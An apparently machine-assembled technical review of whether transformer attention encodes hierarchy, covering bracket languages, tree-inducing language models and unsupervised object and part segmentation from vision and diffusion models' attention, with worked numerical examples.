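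Hierarchical data can also produce attention patterns that do not resemble a tree. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical models on text from a grammar and on text in which each token depends only on the few before it. The model trained on the grammar developed induction heads after about 6,000 steps, while the other never did. These heads use an earlier copy of the current context to predict the next token. A structural probe recovered the grammar's trees from the first model's middle layers with a UUAS of about 90, but the induction heads link repeated passages rather than the parts of a phrase.

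### Matching brackets with flat attention

Brackets make it easier to see how a model can track hierarchy without tree-like attention. The expected pattern is that each closing bracket attends to the last unmatched open bracket, the top of the stack. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such patterns in 2020, and other researchers later proved that a Transformer can process brackets this way. Wen, Liu and colleagues asked in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) whether a successful model has to do so.

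They studied models with two layers. They assumed that the first layer's output depends only on each bracket's type and depth, and that the second layer normalizes the result of attention, which means that it rescales the vector to a fixed length. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Take an unfinished string and insert *β* copies of a matched pair, such as "()", before its last token. The correct next bracket stays the same.
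2. Before normalization, the second layer's attention output is *v* + *βu*, where *v* comes from the original tokens and *u* is the joint contribution of one inserted pair.
3. If *u* is not zero, it dominates as *β* grows. After normalization, only the direction of *u* remains, and the information in *v* about the last unmatched bracket is lost.
4. A model that predicts correctly at every length must therefore have *u* = 0, so the two brackets of a matched pair must cancel out.

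Two contributions cancel if they have the same length and opposite directions. Each contribution is a weight times a transformed vector, so the ratio between the weights on the two brackets must be the same whichever closing bracket is attending to them. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It doesn't limit how much weight the last unmatched bracket gets. Uniform attention satisfies it because the ratio is always 1.

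The table shows a simplified example for the unfinished string "[()()", with a special token at the start. Both rows of weights belong to the last closing bracket.

| | start | [ | ( | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed vector | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Stack-like weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform weights | .17 | .17 | .17 | .17 | .17 | .17 |

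The stack-like weights give (1, 0). The uniform weights give (.17, 0), because the round brackets cancel, and rescaling turns this into (1, 0). Both results encode that a square bracket is still open. If several brackets are open, each combination of type and depth needs its own direction, and the feed-forward network selects the deepest. The vectors encode the hierarchy, and the attention weights are only needed to sum them.

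Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length if the nesting depth is limited. The assumption about the first layer doesn't weaken this result, since it only narrows the range of possible models. However, the proof uses an unusually deep feed-forward network of six layers and places the normalization differently from a standard GPT, for which the guarantee at unlimited length no longer holds. For models that are only nearly perfect on strings of length *N*, they prove a looser version, in which the effect of a matched pair must shrink in proportion to 1/*N*.

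Flat attention has been proved able to work. To find out what training produces, Wen and colleagues trained small models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on similar strings, and those with attention fixed to be uniform did so more than 99% of the time. Most of the attention patterns the other models learned were not stack-like, and the patterns depended on the random starting weights, the learning rate and the way the model encoded positions.

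To measure the variation, they took pairs of models trained from different starting weights and added up the squared differences between their attention tables.

| Trained on | First layer limited to type and depth | Ordinary model, no positions | Ordinary model, with positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete strings | 0.24 | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| Unfinished strings | 0.34 | 14.51 | 11.92 |

For the complete string that Wen and colleagues tested, which had 16 brackets, two tables of random weights differ by 2.85 on average. They conclude that the ordinary models differ almost as much as random tables do. But random tables spread their weight thinly. Two tables that put all their weight on different tokens would differ by about 30, so a value of 2.2 could also come from models that all have fairly flat attention. The results for unfinished strings are more convincing, because some of the ordinary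 models attended mostly to the current bracket and others mostly to the start of the string. Models with a limited first layer, however, learned similar patterns nearly every time, so the choice of architecture matters a great deal.

The balance condition was also useful in practice. The models were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones, and those that violated the condition more had lower accuracy on the long strings. Penalizing a model for changing its predictions when extra matched brackets were added in front reduced the violations and improved accuracy. For models trained on unfinished strings, the violations did not predict accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

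Readable attention can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained other models only to copy bracket strings. Some of these models had heads that attended only to closing brackets, which looks like a step in parsing. This attention doesn't help with copying, because the residual connection can carry each bracket straight to the output without any attention.

However, some models do rely on stack-like attention. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines a trained model whose first layer attends sharply from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking this link made the model's performance collapse. Probes could also decode the nesting depth and the distance to the matching bracket from the hidden states, but removing that information had almost no effect. The attention pattern was therefore a better guide than the probes to what this model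 used.

### What attention can do in principle

Several researchers have designed Transformers by hand to prove that the architecture can parse. In 2023, Haoyu Zhao and colleagues showed that an encoder can run the inside–outside algorithm, which gives the best possible predictions for a masked token when the grammar is known. The inside pass works up from the words, computing how probable each run of words is for each type of phrase, and the outside pass works down from the root, adding what the rest of the sentence implies. In "the old ___ chased cats", the inside pass identifies "chased cats" as a possible verb phrase, and the outside pass determines that the missing word must complete a noun phrase.

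According to Garnier-Brun and colleagues, this construction needs twice as many layers as the sentence has tokens, and one attention head for every phrase symbol in the grammar. For a 16-token sentence, it needs 32 layers, while their own construction needs only four but relies on the tree having a fixed shape. The construction in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* handles grammars in which every symbol splits into two, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The paper reports that trained models closely resemble this construction in their predictions and hidden states.

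Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, cover trees of different shapes. Their grammars have a limited depth, no symbol can contain itself, and all the rules for a given symbol have the same length. The number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar, while the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and with the square of the number of rules. Even small grammars can allow many shapes, so the number of neurons can still be large.

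In this construction, the attention weights depend only on token positions. Two sentences of the same length have identical attention tables even if their trees differ, so no extraction method could tell them apart. Yet the model gives at most negligible probability to words the grammar forbids, because the feed-forward networks compute which tree fits. A proof that Transformers can parse is therefore no reason to expect a sentence's tree to appear in the attention weights.

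### What success guarantees and what training favours

The positive and negative results are compatible. Wen and colleagues' proof, Allen-Zhu and Li's uniform model and the construction by Nandakumar and colleagues show that a model can master a hierarchical language without tree-like attention. The boundary pattern in GPT-2 and the growing blocks in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' encoders show that training can still produce attention that follows the tree.

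How often attention weights reveal the tree seems to depend on the training task, the constraints on the model, and perhaps the language. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained their encoder on the same language to name the root symbol of each string instead of filling in a masked token, and the hierarchy was less clear in the attention weights. They suggest that this is because the model makes its prediction from all the tokens at once, so no single token has to gather information from the whole tree. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, limiting the first layer made the attention patterns much more consistent. The language may matter because an ambiguous grammar forces a model to weigh competing phrases, whereas matched brackets can cancel out. However, uniform attention was enough even for an ambiguous grammar.

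These results are another reason not to treat a low tree score as a sign that a language model lacks syntax. Flat attention probably works less well on real text, though. Allen-Zhu and Li note that their uniform model does much worse than ordinary GPT models when trained on Wikipedia and books. Grammar may not be the main reason, since they also found that a model with only about 100,000 parameters can learn an English grammar derived from the Penn Treebank quite accurately. Real text has many other features that require attention to particular words, such as names that come up again several sentences later.

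## Training attention to follow trees

Experiments with artificial grammars showed that a model can master a hierarchical language with flat attention, but tree-like attention might still make learning easier. Researchers have tested this by building trees into the attention mechanism or by training attention to follow them. If syntax in attention is useful, these models should predict words better, handle unfamiliar sentences better, or learn grammar from less text.

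### Turning multilingual BERT into a parser

Attention weights must first be able to represent a whole tree. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, tested this by attaching a parser to multilingual BERT and fine-tuning both on gold dependencies in 18 languages. To extract a tree from a head, they multiplied each weight Aᵢⱼ by Aⱼᵢ, so that a pair scores high only if both words attend to each other. They then found the maximum spanning tree over these scores. This method recovers all four links in the invented table.

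They also repeated the fine-tuning with most of BERT frozen, to find out which parts can make attention more tree-like. The table shows the UUAS of the best head for each language, and the last column gives the average over all 18 languages.

| Part of BERT trained | English | Czech | French | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Rule: link neighbours) | 36 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| None, before fine-tuning | 47 | 53 | 41 | 45 | 49 |
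| Keys | 53 | 64 | 41 | 44 | 55 |
| Queries | 66 | 74 | 42 | 45 | 63 |
| Keys and queries | 65 | 76 | 43 | 44 | 63 |
| Values | 64 | 72 | 45 | 45 | 64 |
| Dense layers | 60 | 71 | 42 | 44 | 60 |
| Everything | 71 | 78 | 45 | 42 | 66 |

Training only the values worked as well as training the keys and queries, which is surprising because a layer's values play no part in its own attention weights. But they change the hidden states from which later layers compute their keys and queries. When results were averaged over all heads instead of taken from the best one, training the values improved the trees more than training any other part. French barely improved under any setting, and the researchers could not explain why. For Japanese and Chinese, they suspect that multilingual BERT distorts the attention between words by splitting text into single characters.

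Ravishankar and colleagues computed the fine-tuned scores on the same 1,000 sentences per language that they used for training. The scores show that a head can encode most of a tree, but not that it would for a new sentence. On new sentences, the researchers tested only the attached parser. Its UAS was about the same whichever part of BERT they trained, and even when they froze all of it, so more tree-like attention did not make the parser better.

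### Building trees into the architecture

Wang, Lee and Chen (2019), in *Tree Transformer*, designed an encoder in which words attend mainly to other words in the same constituent. It learns the constituents by guessing masked words, without annotated trees. Each layer works as follows:

1. Using an extra set of queries and keys, each word divides a probability of 1 between its left and right neighbours.
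2. The link between two neighbours is the geometric mean of the probabilities they give each other, âᵢ = √(pᵢ,ᵢ₊₁ · pᵢ₊₁,ᵢ).
3. Links can only grow from one layer to the next: aᵢ = aᵢ′ + (1 − aᵢ′)âᵢ, where aᵢ′ is the link in the layer below.
4. The probability that two words share a constituent is the product of all the links between them. The model multiplies the ordinary attention weight by this probability.

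Suppose that "old" gives .36 to "the" and .64 to "dog", "dog" gives .81 to "old" and .19 to "chased", and "chased" gives .19 to "dog" and .81 to "cats". "The" and "cats" have only one neighbour each, so they give it 1. If these probabilities are the same in three layers, the links are:

| Gap | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the / old | .60 | .84 | .94 |
| old / dog | .72 | .92 | .98 |
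| dog / chased | .19 | .34 | .47 |
| chased / cats | .90 | .99 | 1.00 |

In layer 1, "the" and "chased" share a constituent with a probability of .60 × .72 × .19 = .08, so hardly any attention passes between them. By layer 3, the probability has risen to .43.

To extract a tree, Wang and colleagues start at the top layer and find the weakest link. If it is below .8, they cut the sentence there and repeat the search on each part one layer down. Otherwise, they search the same words one layer down. They stop at a chosen lower layer. In the example, they cut between "the old dog" and "chased cats" at layer 3. Layer 2 has no link below .8 within "the old dog", so they move to layer 1 and cut after "the". The result is (the (old dog))(chased cats).

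A ten-layer model trained on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* reached a median F1 of 49.5, compared with 39.8 for the right-branching tree. It found 68% of noun phrases but only 39% of verb phrases, a weakness it shares with trees from ordinary attention. It also predicted masked words slightly better than two ordinary Transformers. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the right word, was 45.7, compared with 48.5 for one with ten layers and 49.2 for a wider one with more parameters than the tree model.

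*StructFormer* (Shen, Tay and colleagues, 2020) uses dependencies instead. A small convolutional network predicts a distance for every gap between words and a height for every word. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance first gives the constituents, and the word with the greatest height in each constituent is its head. In the running example, distances of 2, 1, 4 and 3 and heights of 2.5, 1.5, 4.5, 5 and 3.5 give all four gold dependencies. In practice, the network outputs a probability for every possible dependency, so it can learn from the error in guessing masked words. Each attention weight is then multiplied by the probability that one of the two words depends on the other, and each attention head learns which direction to favour.

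StructFormer reached an F1 of 54.0, a UAS of 46.2 and a UUAS of 61.6 on the same test set. When Shen and colleagues allowed heads to attend only from a word to its dependents, the average UAS fell to 15.2, with a standard deviation of 18.2 between runs. Perplexity rose only from 60.9 to 63.2, which was still slightly better than the ordinary Transformer's 64.1. The model could therefore predict words almost equally well with very different trees.

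### Whether the learned trees hold up

In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) trained a Tree Transformer the size of BERT-base on 51 million tokens. The links between adjacent words were all close to .50 in the first layer, .75 in the second and .875 in the third. These values result when every word divides its probability evenly between its neighbours. Attention in the lower layers then has a fixed preference for nearby words instead of following phrases.

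The differences between the links were small but still produced trees, which Ginn checked on thousands of simple sentences. The model joined the determiner to the noun before the verb 93% of the time. When an adjective came between them, it joined the determiner to the adjective first 82% of the time, whereas most linguists would join the adjective to the noun first. Both results are consistent with a tendency to join the first two words. The model kept relative clauses together only 5% of the time.

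A simpler explanation for the flat links may be the formula for a link in Ginn's reimplementation of the model. As printed, it takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities that a *single* word gives to its neighbours. These probabilities sum to 1, so a link in the first layer could never exceed .50, and even a word that prefers one side by .8 to .2 would get .40. If the code also used this formula, the experiment did not test the original design.

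Ginn also trained models to detect errors in subject–verb agreement. In the harder tests, the training sentences fitted both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun before the verb", while the test sentences fitted only the first rule. The table shows F1 averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Similar sentences | Nearest noun misleads | Many nested clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, from scratch | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
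| Tree version, from scratch | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pretrained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree version, pretrained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

The differences are small and do not consistently favour either design. A model that had learned the right constituents should have done much better in the last two columns.

A model that discovers real structure in a language should also find much the same structure each time it is trained. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three architectures on about 100 million tokens of English, using three random seeds for each. The first is a version of StructFormer with the parser in the middle layers. The second, UDGN, uses a recurrent network to predict the dependencies that guide attention. The third, GPST, builds vectors for phrases and then generates the words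 and the tree together.

None of the models learned the same trees in every run. In StructFormer's first run, the previous word was the predicted head 48% of the time and the next word 32%. In the third run, the figures were 32% and 51%. GPST's trees had an F1 of 16 against purely left-branching trees in one run and 40 in another. Arps and colleagues conclude that the dependency models' trees are not trivial, because no single fixed rule matches them closely. But in all three StructFormer runs, at least 80% of the links joined neighbouring words.

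The trees did not agree well with those of a conventional parser either. StructFormer's UAS was between 14 and 26, and UDGN's was about 20. These scores were low partly because Arps and colleagues took each word's most probable head without requiring the links to form a tree, and the links seldom formed one. GPST did better, with an F1 of 41 in its third run.

An ordinary Transformer had the highest overall accuracy on BLiMP, at 76.3%, followed by StructFormer (73.5%), GPST (72.4%) and UDGN (69.8%). GPST was slightly better than the Transformer at subject–verb agreement (87.6% against 85.6%) but much worse at ellipsis (59.2% against 80.7%). On bracket languages, GPST handled long strings best. StructFormer recovered few of the true bracket pairs but almost always correctly identified which strings of familiar length were valid.

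### Guiding attention with parsed sentences

Trees from a parser avoid the problem of discovering them. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, trained decoders with the architecture of GPT-2 small on 1.8 million automatically parsed sentences. They pushed the attention weights of one head in the last layer towards a target based on the next word:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢ₊₁,ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢ₊₁,ₖ), over all *k* up to *i*

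Here D is the number of links between two words in the tree. At "chased" in the running example, the next word is "cats", which is one link from "chased", two from "dog" and three from "the" and "old". The target weights for these four words, in that order, are therefore .61, .22, .08 and .08. The head has to predict these distances because the model does not yet have access to "cats". The model does not need a parser after training.

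Yoshida and colleagues tested the models on SyntaxGym, a benchmark that checks whether a model assigns lower probability to particular words where the grammar makes them unexpected. They trained each version twice.

| Target for the head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Random distances | 69.0% |
| Distance in the sentence | 70.1% |
| Constituents, binary trees | 73.0% |
| Constituents | 75.8% |
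| Dependencies | 77.1% |

The controls make this good evidence that the syntax itself helped, rather than the extra training signal or a preference for nearby words. The best version came close to the original GPT-2's 78.4%, although GPT-2 was trained on at least 250 times as much text. Training more heads this way or giving the target more influence helped less. This may be why encouraging syntactic attention throughout BERT, as in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did not improve its grammar.

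TreeReg also uses parsed sentences, but it acts on the vectors that selected heads produce and leaves the weights free. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, reasoned that a constituent's vector should be independent of its surroundings. Let hⱼ be the joined outputs of the chosen heads at word *j*, scaled to length 1. The independence of the words from *i* to *j* is

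SCIN(*i*, *j*) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖, where orth(x, y) = x − (x·y)y

Each term is 0 if the two vectors are parallel and 1 if they are perpendicular. A split after word *q* gets the score s(*q*) = SCIN(*i*, *q*) + SCIN(*q*+1, *j*). If the parser splits the constituent after word *p*, the loss is

log Σ exp s(*q*) − s(*p*), summed over all possible splits *q*

The loss is small when the parser's split scores much higher than the others. In the running example, the parser's split is the one after "dog".

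Nandi and colleagues applied this loss to two of the eight heads in layer 12 of a 16-layer decoder. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 80.0% on SyntaxGym and from 72.2% to 74.8% on BLiMP. With random trees, the scores were 71.8% and 73.4%, so correct syntax accounted for all of the SyntaxGym gain but only just over half of the BLiMP gain. The model trained with this loss on half the text beat the ordinary model trained on all of it. Trees extracted from the two heads' outputs had an F1 of 88.4 on the Penn Treebank. The match with the parser's trees was close to random in the first layer, peaked in layer 12 and was close to random again by layer 16, although the loss acted only on layer 12.

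*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a similar control for models that generate brackets along with the words. Models trained on purely left- or right-branching trees predicted words less well than models trained on real parses, and did much worse on grammar tests.

### What a gain says about ordinary models

If training attention to follow correct syntax trees improves a model, then syntactic information is useful and the ordinary model had not fully learned it from the same text. The improvement does not show that ordinary models have tree-like attention or rely on it. A large improvement could even suggest that they lack it, since a model that already had this structure should benefit less from the training.

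The gains tend to shrink as models train on more text. StructFormer's perplexity was 39% lower than an ordinary Transformer's after training on one million tokens, but only 6% lower with five million and 4% lower with 14 million. When Nandi and colleagues continued training Sheared Llama, a pretrained decoder with 1.3 billion parameters, TreeReg added only 1.6 points on SyntaxGym and 1.2 on BLiMP. The pretrained model may already have learned most of what it could learn from trees, or, as they suggest, the way it already processes text may be hard to change.

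Either explanation fits what happened when Wang and colleagues initialized a Tree Transformer from a pretrained BERT. Its training loss fell below that of a Tree Transformer trained from scratch, but its trees were much worse. They concluded that BERT's heads had learned structures quite different from the Tree Transformer's, and that a well-trained model can reduce the loss without producing reasonable trees.

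Larger models can still benefit from a parser's output. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) adds a branch to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B that lets tokens attend to vectors for the parser's phrases. Qwen then scored 83.1% on BLiMP and Llama 84.6%, compared with 80.9% and 80.7% after similar training without trees. Qwen's score fell to 74.4% with random trees and 60.6% with permuted trees, so performance depends on the trees. But the parser supplies them even at test time, so we can't infer much from this result about what the model's original attention heads do.

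## Extracting objects and parts from attention in image models

In images, the structures to recover are objects and their parts. Researchers first tried to extract a single object from a vision transformer and later looked for parts within that object. They seldom trained these methods on annotated images. Several of the methods do not use attention weights.

### Object masks from the summary token

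Many vision transformers have a summary token, which represents no single patch but gathers information from the whole image. Its row in the attention table shows how much weight it gives each patch. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced DINO, a method for training a vision transformer on photographs without labels. The model learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself when the two are given different crops of the same photograph. In the last layer, the summary token attended mainly to objects, and different heads often attended to different objects or parts.

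Caron and colleagues turned a head's attention weights into an object mask by keeping the patches with the largest weights until these held 60% of the total. If a dog fills four patches with a weight of .15 each, and the background patches share the remaining .40 in tiny amounts, the mask covers exactly the dog.

They scored each mask by its intersection over union with a hand-drawn mask, which is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one covers. A mask with the four dog patches and four patches of grass scores 4/8, or 50%. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the average score was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline. DINO's attention therefore contains information about objects. A mask that always covers the middle of the picture would be a harder baseline to beat, because photographers tend to put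 their subject there.

The model trained with labels was slightly better at classifying ImageNet photographs (79.8% against 77.0%), so a model can recognize objects well without attention that outlines them. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applies the same 60% threshold to more models. MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which also learn without labels, produced masks about as good as DINO's. The late layers of a supervised model and of CLIP, which learns from captions, produced much worse masks, but their early and middle layers came closer to DINO's quality.

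### Dividing a graph of patches

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, used the same DINO model but compared the patches with each other. For each patch, they joined the key vectors from all heads in the last layer into one long vector. Their method, LOST, then works as follows:

1. Connect two patches if the dot product of their vectors is at least 0.
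2. Choose the patch with the fewest connections as the seed. This assumes that an object covers less of the picture than the background does, so its patches resemble fewer others.
3. Take the 100 patches with the fewest connections, and add those that are connected to the seed as further seeds.
4. Put a patch in the mask if its dot products with all the seeds add up to at least 0. Keep the connected region around the first seed and draw a box around it.

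If an object fills most of the picture, the first seed can land in the background.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, divided the whole graph at once. Their method, TokenCut, gives a connection a strength of 1 if the cosine similarity of the two patches' keys is at least .2, and .00001 otherwise. It then looks for the split into two groups, A and B, with the smallest normalised cut:

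Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B) / C(A, V) + C(A, B) / C(B, V)

Here V is the set of all patches, C(A, B) is the total strength of the connections between A and B, and C(A, V) is the total from the patches in A to all patches. Connections inside A count twice in C(A, V), once from each end.

Suppose a picture has four patches, one showing a dog's head, one showing its body and two showing grass. The head and body have a similarity of .25, the two grass patches have a similarity of .90, and each dog patch has a similarity of .15 to each grass patch. The table uses these similarities directly and leaves out each patch's similarity to itself.

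| Split | C(A, B) | Ncut |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's head / everything else | .55 | 1.19 |
| Dog / grass | .60 | .80 |
| One grass patch / everything else | 1.20 | 1.52 |

Minimizing C(A, B) alone would separate the dog's head from everything else, because a single patch has few connections to cut. Dividing C(A, B) by each group's total and adding the two results corrects this. The split between dog and grass then gives .60/1.10 + .60/2.40 = .80, the lowest value for any possible split.

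A real picture has far too many possible splits to check, so TokenCut solves an approximate version. Let E be the table of connection strengths and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The method finds the vector **y** that belongs to the second-smallest λ in

(D − E)**y** = λD**y**

The smallest λ is 0, and its vector has the same value for every patch, so it cannot separate them. In the example, **y** is 1 for both dog patches and −.46 for both grass patches. Splitting at the average, .27, separates the dog from the grass. TokenCut takes the side with the largest absolute value, here the dog, as the object.

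Both papers report the localisation rate (CorLoc), the share of images in which the predicted box overlaps an annotated object's box by more than 50%.

| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeBoxes, based on edges in the picture | 31.1 | 31.6 | 28.8 |
| Summary token's attention, best head | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| rOSD, which compares many pictures | 54.5 | 55.3 | 48.5 |
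| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

The only method in the table that uses attention weights scores below rOSD, an older method that does not use DINO. The comparison is not quite fair to attention, because Siméoni and colleagues marked the top 60% of patches rather than the patches that hold 60% of the weight, so the initial mask covers more than half the picture however small the object is. However, they also chose the head that scored best on the test pictures, which favors attention.

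TokenCut is not very sensitive to its similarity threshold, scoring between 67.4 and 68.8 on VOC 2007 for thresholds from 0 to 0.3. It assumes a single object in the foreground, so it misses one of two overlapping objects. A later method, *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023), reached 73.1 on VOC 2007 and 64.4 on the COCO subset.

### What similar keys show

LOST and TokenCut do not use attention weights. A patch's key affects how much weight the patch receives. If two patches have identical keys in a head, every query gives them the same score, so their columns in that head's attention table are identical. They may still give each other hardly any weight, for example if both attend only to the summary token. Two patches with similar keys therefore tend to receive attention from the same places, but they don't necessarily attend to each other.

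These results show that objects can be recovered from vectors that the model uses to compute attention. This is closer to finding a tree in the hidden states than to reading one from the attention weights. LOST also works on networks without attention, though less well. It scored 42.0 on VOC 2007 with VGG16, a convolutional network. Later papers do not always distinguish the vectors from the weights. For example, *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) attributes the results of both methods to the "class-attention mechanism", meaning the attention of the summary token.

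The groups also depend on which vectors are used. Keys usually locate objects better than queries or values, according to the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024). But *CLIP-DINOiser* reports that values are better at separating regions within the background, so values also contain information about regions, even though they aren't used to compute the attention weights.

### Stray patches and register tokens

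Some patches in vision transformers, often of plain background, receive a large weight although they show nothing important, much like attention sinks in language models. Suppose that in the first example a patch of sky gets .40 of the summary token's weight and every other weight shrinks in proportion, so each dog patch has .09. The 60% mask now consists of the sky patch and three of the four dog patches. Its overlap with the dog falls from 100% to 60%, although the relative weights of the dog and the rest of the background have not changed. Unusual patches could also mislead LOST, because they resemble few others and one may become the seed.

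*ULTra* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) attributes such artefacts to tokens with unusually long vectors and points to register tokens, a remedy that Timothée Darcet and colleagues proposed. Registers are extra tokens that belong to no patch. During training, the model learns to store in them information it would otherwise keep in background patches, and researchers ignore them when reading the map. Registers remove one source of error, but they do not guarantee that the remaining weights follow an object's outline.

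### Merging the attention maps of an image generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also compute attention between the parts of a picture. DiffSeg, which Junjiao Tian and colleagues published in 2024, treats each position's row of attention weights as a map of the picture and merges similar maps into regions. Kim, Choi and colleagues similarly compared the rows of neighbouring words.

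Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *Diffuse2Seg*, developed a method that finds regions of several sizes:

1. Run Stable Diffusion 2 on the picture for one step without a text prompt, and combine the attention tables from two of its most detailed layers into one table, A.
2. Place points on a regular grid. Each point starts as a map *f*⁰ that is 1 at the point and 0 elsewhere. Spread it over the picture by finding the map *f* that minimizes

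(1/*p*) Σᵢ ( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ)² )^(*p*/2) + (λ/2) ‖*f* − *f*⁰‖²

3. Measure the difference between every two maps with a symmetric form of the KL divergence, and join the most similar maps step by step into a clustering tree.
4. Cut the tree at six heights. At each height, assign every pixel to the cluster with the highest average map there, and save each connected region as a mask.

In the second step, the first term favours similar values at positions with a large attention weight between them, and the second term keeps the map close to its starting point. The researchers used *p* = 1.6, which lets the map change more sharply at the edge of an object than *p* = 2 does.

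Because a picture contains many objects and parts, the masks were scored by average recall, the share of annotated masks that the method finds with up to 1,000 proposed masks per picture, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. The table shows results without edge sharpening. UnSAM and SOHES merge patches with similar DINO vectors, and CutLER is a detector trained on masks from normalised cuts.

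| Method | SA-1B | ADE20K | EntitySeg | PACO (parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse2Seg | 20.7 | 22.5 | 23.8 | 13.6 |
| DiffSeg | 16.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 9.8 |
| UnSAM | 16.4 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| SOHES | 11.0 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| CutLER | 17.0 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 10.7 |

This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about objects and parts of different sizes. It does not show that weights are better than keys for this purpose, because Stable Diffusion and DINO differ in their training, architecture and resolution. The procedure matters as much as the source, since DiffSeg uses the same generator as Diffuse2Seg but scores no better than UnSAM on three of the four datasets.

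Average recall does not penalize false answers, a weakness it shares with the accuracies for single dependencies. When Hümmer and colleagues cut the tree at six heights instead of three, recall rose from 16.3 to 18.1 in one test, while average precision fell from 1.9 to 1.8. Precision is hard to interpret here because a mask can show a real part that nobody annotated. Still, a fair baseline would have to propose the same number of masks, for example regions of similar colour.

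Much higher scores in this field usually come from a second network trained on the extracted masks. A segmentation network trained on Diffuse2Seg's masks reached 43.5 on SA-1B, and one trained on UnSAM's masks reached 41.9. SAM, Meta's supervised model, scored 60.8, but Meta used SAM to produce many of the masks in SA-1B. The method used to sharpen the masks' edges after extraction also makes a large difference. *Segment Anything without Supervision* reports a recall of 15.3 for UnSAM's masks with an older sharpening method and 23.9 with a neural network. That difference is about twice the gap between Diffuse2Seg and UnSAM in the table.

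### Where the nesting comes from

A clustering algorithm that merges groups step by step always returns nested groups. If it returns a dog, its head and its ear as nested regions, the nesting alone does not show that the model has a hierarchy.

UnSAM first finds whole objects with CutLER. The procedure underlying CutLER applies a normalised cut to DINO's keys, masks out the object it finds and cuts again. UnSAM then crops each object, runs the crop through DINO and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring groups of patches whose keys are most similar, averaging their keys. It saves the groups each time the highest remaining similarity drops below the next in a series of thresholds, which run from 0.6 down to 0.1. UnSAM produces an average of 334 masks per image.

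Suppose an object has four patches in a row, and the similarities between neighbours are .55, .35 and .45. If we ignore the effect of averaging, the first two patches merge at a threshold of .5, the last two at .4, and the two pairs merge with each other at .3. The result is ((1 2)(3 4)), a tidy hierarchy of parts. DINO determines which patches merge first, but the algorithm guarantees that the groups nest, so random similarities would produce an equally tidy hierarchy.

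Diffuse2Seg also gets its levels from a clustering tree. Its clusters of points nest exactly, but its masks may not nest exactly, because the method assigns the pixels again at every height of the tree.

ULTra clusters maps of influence. For a target patch, Hosseini and colleagues compute a table for every layer below it:

C = I + average over heads of (G⁺ ∘ A)

A is the attention table, and G measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the sum of the numbers in the target's vector. The ⁺ sets negative values to 0, and ∘ multiplies the tables cell by cell. As in attention rollout, the method multiplies the tables of all these layers, and the target's row in the product is its map. The method then clusters the maps hierarchically into a preset number of groups. The hierarchy comes from the clustering, and the final result is only one level of it.

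With a DINO model and no further training, ULTra reached a mean overlap of 35.6% on COCO-Stuff, compared with 30.2% for the best earlier method it was compared against. ULTra also checked its maps by masking parts of the picture and measuring how far a patch's vector moved in a CLIP model. On VOC photographs, masking the regions ranked most influential moved the vector by 17.5, and masking those ranked least influential moved it by 14.7. The maps do reflect influence, but the difference is modest.

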